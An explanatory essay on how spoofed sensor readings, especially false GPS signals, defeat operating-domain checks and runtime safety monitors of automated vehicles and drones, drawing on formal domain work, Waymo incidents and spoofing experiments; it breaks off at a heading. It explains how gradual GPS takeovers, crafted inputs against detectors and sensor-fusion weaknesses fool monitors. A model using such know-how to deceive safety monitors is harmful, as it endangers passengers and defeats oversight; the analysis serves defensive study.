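# Sensor spoofing and the operating domain: how false readings undermine conditional safety guarantees

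## Operating domains and guarantees that hold only inside them

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle, also called its operating domain, is the set of conditions in which engineers designed it to work safely, such as certain roads, areas, speeds, weather and traffic. A proof that the vehicle is safe applies only in those conditions. A driverless bus or a drone normally has to use its own sensors to determine whether it is currently in them. An adversary can spoof a sensor by feeding it a false signal or showing it a false scene, and the vehicle may then keep operating in conditions the proof doesn't cover. The proof is still correct but no longer applies, and the vehicle may have no sensor reading that reveals this.

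The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road-vehicle engineering. Standard J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, counts among the operating conditions any restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. European law adopts this definition almost word for word. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated valet parking and of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise them. The conditions include rain and snow, fog, time of day, light intensity, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. The vehicle must also detect when one of these conditions is no longer met,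 and anticipate when it is about to leave the ODD. The clause containing these requirements sets no error rate for them.

A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved similar rules in June 2026, the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, went to the contracting parties on 30 July. They have six months to object, so it can be adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, according to the United Nations notice (2026). The draft global technical regulation would require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, road conditions and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the surrounding traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

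### The domain as a formula

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objected that SAE's wording leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and built the concept up starting with the attribute, one measurable feature of the surroundings with a set of possible values. For example, road type might be motorway, regional or rural, the presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and speed is a real number. If the attributes have value sets V₁ to Vₙ, the *operational domain* is the set of all their combinations, V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ. It contains everything a vehicle could meet, as far as the chosen attributes can describe it.

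A statement compares one attribute with one value, as in "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". An operational design domain (ODD) specification joins statements with "and" and "not", which together can also express "or". The ODD is the subset of the operational domain for which the specification is true.

The operational domain is easy to confuse with the operational design domain (ODD). The operational domain describes the world that vehicles drive in, whereas an ODD belongs to one particular system and can change whenever its makers change a sensor. ASAM, a standards association of carmakers, suppliers and tool vendors, distinguishes them slightly differently in its concept document for a language called OpenODD. In that document, the operational domain is what the world actually is, and the ODD is what the system can handle. Version 1.0.0 of the language, released in April 2025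 (ASAM, 2025), also models the *current* operational domain, meaning the situation the vehicle is in at that moment.

The concept document requires the language to classify every situation as "in" or "out", including uncertain or fuzzy ones. A vehicle needs this sharp boundary because it must begin to stop at some definite point. But measurements are rarely as clear-cut as the definition.

### A shuttle with a ten-kilometre domain

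Take a shuttle bus with approval only for the first 10 km of one mapped road, in dry weather, at up to 40 km/h. Write *s* for its distance along the road from the starting point and *v* for its speed. Its state is x = (road, s, rain, v), and in Shakeri's manner its domain is

D = { x : road = mapped road ∧ 0 ≤ s ≤ 10 km ∧ rain = false ∧ v ≤ 40 km/h }

The sign ∧ means "and", so the shuttle is outside its operating domain if any one of the statements is false. It can restore the last condition by braking, but it cannot control the rain.

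The formula also omits fog and darkness, and whether the shuttle may run in them depends on a convention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification allows every value of an attribute it omits, so the shuttle may run at midnight in fog. ASAM's language also offers a restrictive convention, which forbids whatever the specification omits. Ten minutes after a downpour, "rain = false" is true, but the road is still wet and the shuttle brakes less well than on a dry one. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether "dry weather" covers that case.

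Checking a situation against an operational design domain (ODD) is easy once someone has written the ODD as a formula. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates readable descriptions of an ODD and a current situation into logic, then passes both to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. In the paper's example, a parking assistant's ODD requires a parking space more than 12 m long on a curve. It excludes any space with a puddle or snow on its surface if the space is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. The solver correctly finds that a snow-covered 13 m space on the shoulder of a curve is outside the ODD. In tests with up to 5,000 situations, run against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, the running time grew roughly in line with the number of situations.

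The domain check starts from a written description of the situation. If the entry for the surface were "dry" instead of "snow-covered" and everything else stayed the same, the same formula would place the parking space inside the domain, and the solver's logic would still be correct. The hard part of a domain check is describing the world accurately before the solver runs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

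A conditional guarantee consists of an operating domain and a proof that the system is safe within it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for such proofs, with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

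The shuttle's world model would cover how fast the shuttle brakes on dry asphalt, how pedestrians step into the road and how other cars behave. The specification might cap the yearly probability of injuring someone. The verifier's output could take several forms, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). They count levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 8 is testing with a known bound on how much is left uncovered, and level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

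Because the guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", it depends on the model's assumptions, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge "may hold only part of the time". They conclude that designers must represent the model's domain of applicability and take it into account, and that the model, or the relevant aspects of it, should be auditable or monitorable at run time. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check during the drive whether the assumptions about the ODD still hold and trigger a backup action when they do not, ahead of time if possible.

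Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. That seems right, and it applies to testing as much as to proof. If a car drives a million miles without its safety driver stepping in, that is evidence of a low failure rate in the same operating domain. Even there, they point out, people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

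A safety guarantee can also account for the chance that its model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, an hour's drive takes 36,000 steps and the bound is about 96.5%. This calculation needs a reliable estimate of ε. Engineers can estimate it from past records for weather or worn parts, but such records are a poor guide when an adversary chooses when to attack.

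### The true state and the readings

In its simplest form the shuttle's guarantee is

if x ∈ D, then the system is safe

where x is the true state: where the shuttle really is, whether rain is really falling. The shuttle never has x. It has readings, y, and these depend on x, on noise and faults in the sensors, and on anything an adversary adds. Its domain check is a rule that takes y and returns "inside" or "outside". To get any use out of the guarantee, the shuttle's makers need a second statement:

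if the check returns "inside", then x ∈ D

The verifier proves that the system is safe while it is inside its operating domain. To conclude that the system is safe whenever its sensors report "inside", we also need that report to be correct. The verifier's proof, however rigorous, provides no evidence of that.

Suppose the shuttle is 12 km along the road, outside D, but its readings put it at 8 km. The check returns "inside", a mistake called false acceptance. The guarantee is still logically true, because it begins "if x ∈ D" and so applies only to a shuttle inside D. But nobody has shown that the shuttle is safe on the stretch of road where it is now carrying passengers.

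The notation in the formal literature makes it easy to miss the gap between measured and actual conditions. Shakeri defines the current operational domain as the values of the attributes at the present time and place, and ODD monitoring as ensuring that the current operational domain "measured by an AV's sensors" satisfies the specification. He shows that the current situation belongs to the ODD exactly when the specification is true of it. That equivalence holds for any list of values, including a false one, so it carries over to the road only where measured and actual values agree. Shakeri acknowledges this and leaves methods for handling measurement error, which is the shuttle's problem, to later work.

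Dalrymple and colleagues separate states from observations more carefully. In the formal appendix to their paper, the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, takes past observations and actions as input, but not states of the world. Their world model takes a state and an action and returns possible pairs of a new state and an observation. The link between state and observation is therefore part of the world model, where a modeller can represent false sensor readings. The paper's sketch of a world model for a program that translates computer code includes a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Its sketch for a self-driving car includes the car's other components, nearby people and objects, the road space, time of day, weather and human preferences, but no attacker.

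### What the sensors measure

Four kinds of sensor supply most of y, and none of them measures a domain attribute quite directly.

A satellite navigation receiver uses signals from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit, and the receiver measures when the signals arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 m in a microsecond, so the receiver can convert differences in arrival time into differences in distance. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The receiver therefore measures time and calculates its position from it, assuming that the signals came from the satellites.

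Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The echo from an object at distance d returns after a time 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, so an echo from 30 m away takes 200 billionths of a second. Many thousands of echoes make up a cloud of points, from which software picks out cars, people and kerbs. The shuttle can also compare the cloud with its stored map to work out where it is.

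A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, but a single image does not record distances. Software, usually a neural network, infers lane markings, road signs, rain on the lens and wet asphalt from patterns in that light.

Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own motion. Accelerometers measure its acceleration, and gyroscopes measure its rate of turn. They need no outside signal, so they are hard to interfere with from a distance by radio or light. However, position estimates based on them drift. A computer integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant accelerometer error b grows into a position error of ½bt² after time t. An error of 0.01 m/s² amounts to 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Vehicles therefore use inertial sensors to track position between fixes from GNSS, lidar or cameras, and use those fixes to correct the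 drift. Combining several sensors' readings into one estimate is called sensor fusion.

Sensors also help determine where the boundary of the domain lies. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri examined an automated lane-keeping system, which under UN rules must detect at least 150 m ahead to drive at 130 km/h. In a driving simulator, a camera alone detected a vehicle at up to 204.8 m by day and 135.0 m at night. Adding lidar raised the night figure to 193.4 m. A car with only the camera must therefore exclude night driving at that speed from its ODD, while a car with both sensors meets the range requirement at night. These ranges were simulated for a single scene, but in general a vehicle's sensors limit what it can safely do and are also used to check whether it is within those limits.

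### The fallback

When the check finds that the vehicle is outside its operating domain, the vehicle switches to its fallback. A drone may land or fly home, and a car with a driver's seat may hand over to a person. Under the European regulation, a fully automated vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, meaning that the vehicle is stable and at a standstill. The vehicle should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², warn its passengers and other road users, and stop in the safest place that the traffic and road allow.

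At 40 km/h, the shuttle needs about 15 m and just under three seconds to stop when braking at that limit. It therefore has to start braking at least 15 m before the 10 km mark, and earlier if its position is uncertain. This is one reason for the requirement to anticipate exits.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar provision. Switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. This system would have its own, smaller safety specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. The backup still needs some assumptions about the sensors, because the shuttle has to locate the traffic and the edge of the road to find the safest place to stop, and it can locate them only from y. The European regulation lets a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition once self-checks, an operator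 or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Where self-checks alone suffice, the vehicle may resume driving based on readings from the same sensors that prompted the stop.

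## The ways a domain check can be wrong

A domain check returns one of two answers, so it can make two kinds of error. Here *h* is the shuttle's check and, as before, x is the true state, y the readings and D the operating domain.

- *False acceptance*: h(y) = "inside", but x ∉ D.
- *False rejection*: h(y) = "outside", but x ∈ D.

Both definitions compare the answer with the true state, regardless of whether the readings are accurate. If the shuttle is 5 km along its road and its receiver reports 6 km, the reading is wrong but the answer "inside" is right. An accurate reading can also lead to a wrong answer. A rain sensor covers only one small patch of windscreen, so in the first seconds of a shower it can correctly report that the patch is dry while rain is falling on the road.

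Ordinary noise produces both errors near a boundary. Suppose the shuttle's position readings are normally distributed around its true position with a standard deviation of 2 m. A check that accepts every reading up to 10,000 m will accept a shuttle at 10,001 m about 31% of the time. If engineers move the threshold back by 6 m, or three standard deviations, the rate of false acceptance just past the 10 km line falls to about 0.13%, or one reading in 740. But the check will then reject a shuttle at 9,996 m, which is inside the domain, about 84% of the time. A check that rejected every reading would never make a false acceptance, but the shuttle could never run, so the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other.

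False acceptance from noise usually ends quickly. At 40 km/h the shuttle travels 11 m in a second, and by then only an error of more than five standard deviations could keep its reading inside the original line. Real satellite errors can last longer, such as when buildings reflect the signals. An adversary can sustain the error. If a false signal shifts every reading back by 4 km, a shuttle at 12 km gets a reading of 8 km, and the 6 m margin makes no difference. The margin would have to be at least as large as the shift, which would shorten a 10 km route by 4 km.

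False rejection is usually the less dangerous error and mostly causes delays, although an attacker may trigger it to stop a car or force a drone down.

### Spoofing and its neighbours

Four different events can leave the shuttle with a wrong answer, and they act on different parts of the system.

| Event | True state | Readings | Software and stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: a false satellite signal shifts the shuttle's position | as before | false but plausible | intact |
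| Jamming: radio noise drowns the satellite signals | as before | missing | intact |
| Hacking: an intruder changes "10 km" to "20 km" in the stored domain | as before | true | altered |
| Innocent change: a burst water main floods the road | changed | true, but perhaps silent about the flood | intact |

The effect of jamming depends on how the check handles missing readings. A check that treats a missing position as "outside" will stop the shuttle, which is a false rejection if the shuttle is still inside the domain. If the check instead estimates position from inertial sensors, their drift can cause a false acceptance after some minutes.

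A hacker needs access to the vehicle's computers or to its manufacturer's. Signed software and access controls help against hacking, but they do nothing against spoofing, because the program still runs as written. Unlike floods and burst pipes, all three attacks can be deliberately timed. An attacker can wait for an evening when the shuttle is full and the road past the 10 km mark is under repair.

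### Two routes around the guarantee

The attacker can falsify a domain attribute, as when the false signal moves the shuttle's reading from 12 km to 8 km. A wet road that looks dry to the camera, or a side road that the shuttle mistakes for the mapped one, would have the same effect.

An attacker can also make the shuttle unsafe while all four attributes in its formula remain true. Say the shuttle is 5 km along the mapped road, in dry weather, at 30 km/h. The check correctly returns "inside". But an attacker interferes with the lidar so that its point cloud omits a pedestrian ahead, and the shuttle doesn't brake. The guarantee that a shuttle in D is safe then fails, even though the shuttle is in D.

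The proof must have relied on a premise that the guarantee leaves out. Call it F: the readings stay within some stated error of the true state. The verifier really proved

if x ∈ D and F, then the system is safe

The passengers are equally unprotected from the attack on the lidar whether or not engineers write F into the domain, but that choice determines whether the check was wrong. If they include F, the attack takes the shuttle outside its domain, so the answer "inside" is a false acceptance, and the check must also detect unfaithful sensors. If they leave F out, the check made no mistake, but one lidar attack refutes the makers' published guarantee.

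*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such a premise enters a proof. The tool combines proofs, simulation tests and outside assumptions into one safety argument. In one case, an emergency brake measures the distance to the car in front with three sensors and takes the median of their readings. The radar has a guaranteed error bound if the car in front has at least a certain width, and the laser sensor has one if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If two readings are within the bound, the median must be too, so Vin and colleagues can prove that the distance is accurate wherever the conditions for radar and laser both hold. They use tests for everything else. The proof assumes that the manufacturers' specifications are true.

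Suppose somebody spoofs the laser on a clear day, with a wide car 30 m ahead. Both stated conditions hold. The radar reads 30.5 m, the camera briefly misreads the distance as 45 m, and the laser gives a false reading of 60 m. The median is 45 m, which comes from the camera, the only sensor without a guarantee.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for this field, proposes contracts that list sensor quality among a component's assumptions, alongside its operating domain. The component should report "unknown" or a degraded status when an assumption fails. That would help with jamming, a dirty lens or two sensors that disagree. But a component can report only the failures it detects, so it would not report a false reading that is plausible and agrees with the others.

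### Are stickers on the road a false reading?

The definitions are hard to apply when the attacker changes the road itself. Researchers have put stickers on asphalt that a lane-keeping system detects as lane markings. One can call this a false reading, because the system detects a line bending to the left while the two lane lines painted by the road authority have not moved. On that view, the system's value for "lane boundary" is false, but the road is still in the domain.

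One can equally call the reading true, because the stickers are real and the camera accurately recorded the light from them. The road now has irregular markings, so if the domain requires regular markings, the car has left its domain and the check has missed it.

Whether a camera is right to report a line that the road authority did not set depends on how the specification defines a lane marking. The camera is right if the definition covers any line visible on the surface, but its software is wrong if the definition covers only the boundary the authority set. Position has no such ambiguity, because the signals that reach a vehicle's receiver don't change where the vehicle is.

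A manufacturer has an obvious reason to say that any successful attack took the vehicle outside its domain, because nothing could then refute the guarantee. But the manufacturer would still have to explain why the domain check failed, since European rules require the vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its domain.

Narrowing a domain can be a good repair if someone can tell when the vehicle has reached the new limit. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled software that might let a car drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had the change by 20 April 2026, according to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. An operator can check a weather limit against forecasts and rain sensors. Checking a limit such as "no misleading stickers" would depend on the camera that the stickers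 mislead, unless the car could also compare the lane lines it detects with a stored map.

### What a check can observe

A domain condition is *monitorable* if some rule over the quantities that the vehicle observes can decide whether it holds. Let Y(x) be the set of all readings that can occur when the true state is x. A check that never errs exists exactly when

Y(x) ∩ Y(x′) = ∅ for every x ∈ D and every x′ ∉ D

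A domain check can be free of errors exactly when no reading can arise both inside and outside the domain. If some reading y can arise in both, the check gives it a single answer, which is wrong in one of the two states. If no reading can arise in both, a check makes no errors when it answers "inside" whenever y belongs to Y(x) for some state x in the domain D, where Y(x) is the set of readings that can arise in x.

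The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) explicitly requires this single answer in its design for agents built on language models. A monitor uses sensor data to estimate the state of the world, and a guardrail gives a verdict on that estimate. The guardrail must give identical estimates the same verdict so that auditors can reproduce it. If a state inside the domain and a state outside it produce the same estimate, choosing the verdict at random would not fix the check, because it would then sometimes be wrong in each state.

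Noise already makes the sets overlap near the 10 km line, and spoofing enlarges them. If an attacker can give the shuttle at 12 km every reading it would get at 8 km without spoofing, no rule can tell the two places apart. Adding a sensor that the attacker can't falsify would make them distinguishable again.

Regulators sometimes ask for more than a domain check can guarantee. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving autonomously outside the disclosed domain (California DMV, 2025). If a vehicle works out its position from signals that others can imitate, its manufacturer may be able to certify this as the intent of the design, but can hardly certify that it will be true on every journey.

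Some other limits of a domain can't be detected by a car's sensors, even when their readings are accurate. Local emergency officials in California may declare temporary no-entry zones for driverless vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cameras can't see the boundary of such a zone, so the officials send it to the manufacturer. The check then depends on the boundary being passed correctly from the officials to the manufacturer and from the manufacturer to the car.

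In computer science, "monitorability" concerns a limit on what a monitor can decide while a program runs. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019), a monitor processes a run event by event, reaches any verdict after finitely many events and can't revoke it. The monitor is *sound* if its verdicts are never wrong and *complete* if it reaches one for every run. It can be both only for a property that all runs have or that none have. To see why, suppose the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, has the property. A complete monitor must accept it at once and, because it can't revoke the verdict, must also accept every run that could follow. Since the monitor is sound, every run must have the property. If the empty run lacks the property, the same argument shows that no run has it.

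A monitor can report that the shuttle has left its domain, but it can't confirm mid-route that the shuttle never will. A domain check avoids this limit by testing again at each moment whether the shuttle is inside its domain. But the monitors of Aceto and colleagues observe the events that actually took place, whereas the shuttle has only sensor readings of them, which can be wrong.

### From formulas to learned monitors

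The simplest monitor is a formula over attributes, like the shuttle's. At the other extreme, a monitor may define the domain by the ranges and distributions of the data that reach a neural network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, describes both kinds and those in between. It also points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't write down the full operating conditions. A domain formula is therefore hard to write for the component that most needs one.

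Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, learn the monitor instead and try the method on a driving case. They define the domain as the conditions under which using the machine-learning components doesn't endanger the system. The monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave that domain. They refine the monitor with counterexamples. In this kind of refinement, an algorithm proposes a monitor, searches for a situation where its prediction is wrong, adds that situation to the training data and tries again.

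A simulator can supply the true state during training, which lets the algorithm identify the monitor's errors, but on the road the monitor has only the observations. The search also finds only counterexamples that the simulator can generate, so if the simulator doesn't include spoofed signals, training never requires the monitor to distinguish them from genuine ones.

The same gap shows up in the mathematics of Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. One of their examples is an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The specification sets a minimum distance between the plane and the vehicles, but the monitor has only their perceived positions. It works out which courses of events could have produced its readings:

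P(events | readings) ∝ P(events) × P(readings | events)

The monitor then averages the risk of a violation over those courses and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Skurka and colleagues note that even the ideal monitor, the one with the smallest mean squared error, can estimate the risk wrongly, because the readings don't fully determine what happens. They therefore learn a range for each probability instead of a single value, and compute the highest risk that any model within the ranges allows. If the true system's probabilities are within the ranges, the result is never lower than the ideal monitor's estimate.

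Using cautious ranges is sensible protection against having too little data, but it relies on P(readings | events), which the monitor learns from simulation runs. A spoofer changes that relation. If the false readings are typical of an empty runway, the formula gives most of the weight to an empty runway, so the estimated risk is low. Cautious ranges around the relation learned from simulation may not include the one the spoofer creates.

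An *out-of-distribution detector* scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, without modeling events, and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Suppose engineers set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary camera images pass. At ten images a second, the detector wrongly rejects one every two seconds on average, so the shuttle has to combine several results before it stops. The detector also checks less than the domain check does, because it only tests whether an image looks ordinary. If the road at 12 km looks just like the road at 8 km, its image will pass.

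An attacker can also craft inputs to pass the check. In a simple model, the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of equal size *w* but varying sign. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can choose the direction of each change so that it lowers the score, for a total drop of εnw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only εw√n. The crafted change is therefore √n times as effective, or 1,000 times for an image of a million pixels. This means a detector can be very stable under natural noise and still be fooled by a change too faint for a person to notice.

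Real detectors are not linear, though many are nearly so for small changes in the input. In the model, the attacker also has full knowledge of the weights and control over every pixel. An attacker at the roadside has neither, and can alter only the scene or the light entering the lens. The factor of 1,000 therefore does not predict what would happen on the road, but it does mean that an error rate measured on natural images is poor evidence about images an adversary has chosen.

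### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Domain checks can also fail without an attack, and a run of incidents in late 2026 resembles such a failure. Three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates the three entries to 9 November and counts eight other closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). It attributed the entries to its driving system, not to outside interference.

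They count as false acceptances only if a closed lane was outside the domain. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that in California the manufacturer states the domain in its permit application and the DMV reviews it. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. Its description of road types and conditions doesn't mention construction zones or closed lanes.

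Under the permissive assumption, which allows whatever a specification omits, the closure was therefore inside the domain. It was arguably outside, because the statement covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing", and a lane behind cones is accessible only to the road crew. Waymo can also set narrower operating limits around certain road features under the statement, and these may have excluded work zones. Still, the closure was not clearly outside the stated domain, and on the published wording the entries look more like bad driving inside it than a failed domain check.

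An earlier recall points to two different failures behind such entries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report attributes the Bay Area entries to a failure to recognise the zone, too high a priority for avoiding other hazards, or both. If "lane open to traffic" had been a domain attribute, a car that missed the signs would have made a false acceptance, but a car that recognised the zone and entered it to avoid another hazard would have checked the domain correctly and then made a bad decision.

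The June remedy addressed both. It improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, before the check is conclusive. By October the cars were entering closed lanes again.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November, and that Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways in every market. A closed freeway lane in California is now outside the permitted domain because the whole freeway is. To respect that limit, a car has to identify which road it is on rather than recognise cones. This is much easier, as long as the car's position reading is correct.

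## False position: spoofed satellite navigation in drones and cars

An operating domain usually depends more on position than on any other attribute. Two of the four conditions in the shuttle's formula concern position, as do the predefined areas and routes in European approvals. A vehicle with a wrong position may also read the wrong speed limit or road category from its stored map.

Researchers have mostly spoofed position to push a car out of its lane or a drone off its course. They were not trying to get either past an operating-domain check, so the effect on such a check can only be inferred.

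### Why civilian signals are easy to imitate

Cockfield (2026) explains in *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* that navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth and that their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. The civilian signals follow a published format, and for most of their history they carried no proof of who sent them. A nearby transmitter can therefore produce signals in the same format at higher power. The receiver locks onto the stronger signals and calculates the position the attacker intended.

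In a crude attack, the attacker jams the receiver and then sends it false signals, so the reported position disappears for a while and comes back somewhere else. A gradual takeover avoids both the gap and the jump. The attacker starts with false signals that match the genuine ones, and so give the same position, and makes them stronger until the receiver tracks them instead. The attacker then changes their timing little by little. A change of three billionths of a second alters a measured distance by about 1 m.

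Suppose the shuttle drives its route at 40 km/h while its false position falls behind the true one by 1 m every second, so that no reading jumps. When the reported distance reaches 10 km, after about sixteen and a half minutes, the shuttle is almost 11 km along the road, and its check has been returning false acceptances for the last kilometre. The reported speed would be about 9% too low, which the shuttle could detect by comparing it with the speed from a wheel sensor.

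### The drone at White Sands

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin tried such an attack on a small helicopter drone hovering on autopilot at White Sands, New Mexico. False GPS signals from a transmitter more than half a kilometre away made the drone's calculated position rise, so the autopilot descended to compensate. A safety pilot took manual control before the drone hit the ground. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues published the theory and the field tests in 2014 as *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*. They consider an aircraft captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity, and they achieved only rudimentary control after capture.

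The autopilot worked as designed, but the error it corrected existed only in the readings, so it moved the real aircraft in the opposite direction to the false drift. A drone approved to fly over a single field could leave it in the same way. If its position readings drift inwards from the edge, the autopilot steers it outwards, and the domain check still returns "inside".

### Spoofing in aviation today

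Spoofing now happens daily in several parts of the world. Airliners broadcast their satellite-derived positions about twice a second, and anyone can receive the broadcasts. In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues searched these broadcasts for jumps in position too large for any airliner to have flown. After such a jump, the reported position often traces a circle or polygon. The size of the shape and the speed of movement around it give some idea of what the spoofer meant to mislead.

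| Region | Regular spoofing | Width of the false track | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, several areas | since at least 2018, rising rapidly since 2023 | 2 to 11 km | cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones |
| India–Pakistan border | since about 30 May 2024 | about 300 to 380 m | small military drones |
| Myanmar | since about August 2024 | 60 to 400 m | small commercial drones |

Spoofing appeared in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, around 9 November 2024. Lo and colleagues also list Georgia, Azerbaijan, Israel, Iran, Iraq, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf as affected areas. They found six separate spoofing events in Myanmar on 1 March 2025, the largest affecting 37 aircraft within 24 hours. Elsewhere, some spoofed signals give the position of an airport, which can make a drone land or refuse to fly.

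The movement of the false positions suggests what the spoofing is aimed at. Near Smolensk, for instance, the false position moves at about 200 km/h, close to the cruising speed of a Shahed-136 attack drone and far below an airliner's 900 km/h. If the targets are attack drones, airliners are affected unintentionally, and an automated drone flying through the same area could also receive a false position without being a target. Spoofing affects ships too. A year-long investigation identified 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016.

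These maps probably miss a good deal of spoofing because they depend on airliners flying nearby and on volunteers' ground stations. Events on the India–Pakistan border vanished from the data during the fighting of spring 2025, most likely because airliners were avoiding the area. The method also relies on sudden jumps in reported position, so it would miss a well-executed gradual takeover.

### How a car weighs its sources of position

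Most self-driving cars combine GNSS with other sensors, and engineers long regarded this sensor fusion as a promising defence against spoofing. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this defence on the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system used in robotaxis. The software uses inertial sensors to predict the car's motion 200 times a second. It corrects the prediction five times a second by matching a lidar point cloud to a map, and once a second using GNSS. Baidu's engineers had measured the software's accuracy at about 5 cm.

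A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain estimates, determines how far each correction goes. In one dimension, let *p* be the filter's current position estimate and *z* a new reading. Each has a variance, the square of its typical error: *U* for the estimate and *R* for the reading. The filter changes its estimate to

p + K(z − p), where K = U / (U + R)

The more uncertain the estimate is relative to the reading, the more of the difference between them the filter adds to the estimate. The filter also rejects outliers or limits their effect, typically when (z − p)² / (U + R) exceeds 3.84. If the stated variances are right, about one genuine reading in twenty exceeds this threshold.

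Suppose GNSS has a typical error of 10 cm. If the filter's own estimate has an uncertainty of 5 cm, K, the weight given to GNSS, is 0.2, and a false reading can be up to 22 cm off before the filter treats it as an outlier. A reading at that limit moves the estimate by 4 cm. If the uncertainty is 20 cm, K rises to 0.8, the limit rises to 44 cm, and a reading at the limit moves the estimate by 35 cm. Quadrupling the uncertainty increases the attacker's effect eightfold because it both raises the weight of GNSS and widens the outlier limit.

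Shen and colleagues replayed a recorded drive of about four minutes and searched each ten-second stretch for the false GNSS readings that would cause the largest deviation. The car must deviate by about 0.9 m to leave a local road. In 76% of the stretches, even the worst sequence could not push it that far, because sensor fusion let the lidar correct each small error before the next false reading arrived. In an artificial drive without sensor noise, the deviation never exceeded 8 cm.

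In 14% of the stretches, however, the deviation passed 2 m and grew exponentially. The false readings had shifted the estimate so far that the lidar's correct positions failed the outlier test, and the filter discarded them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It correlated most strongly with the filter's uncertainty at the start and the uncertainty that the lidar software reported for its own position. Both vary with ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching.

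### FusionRipper

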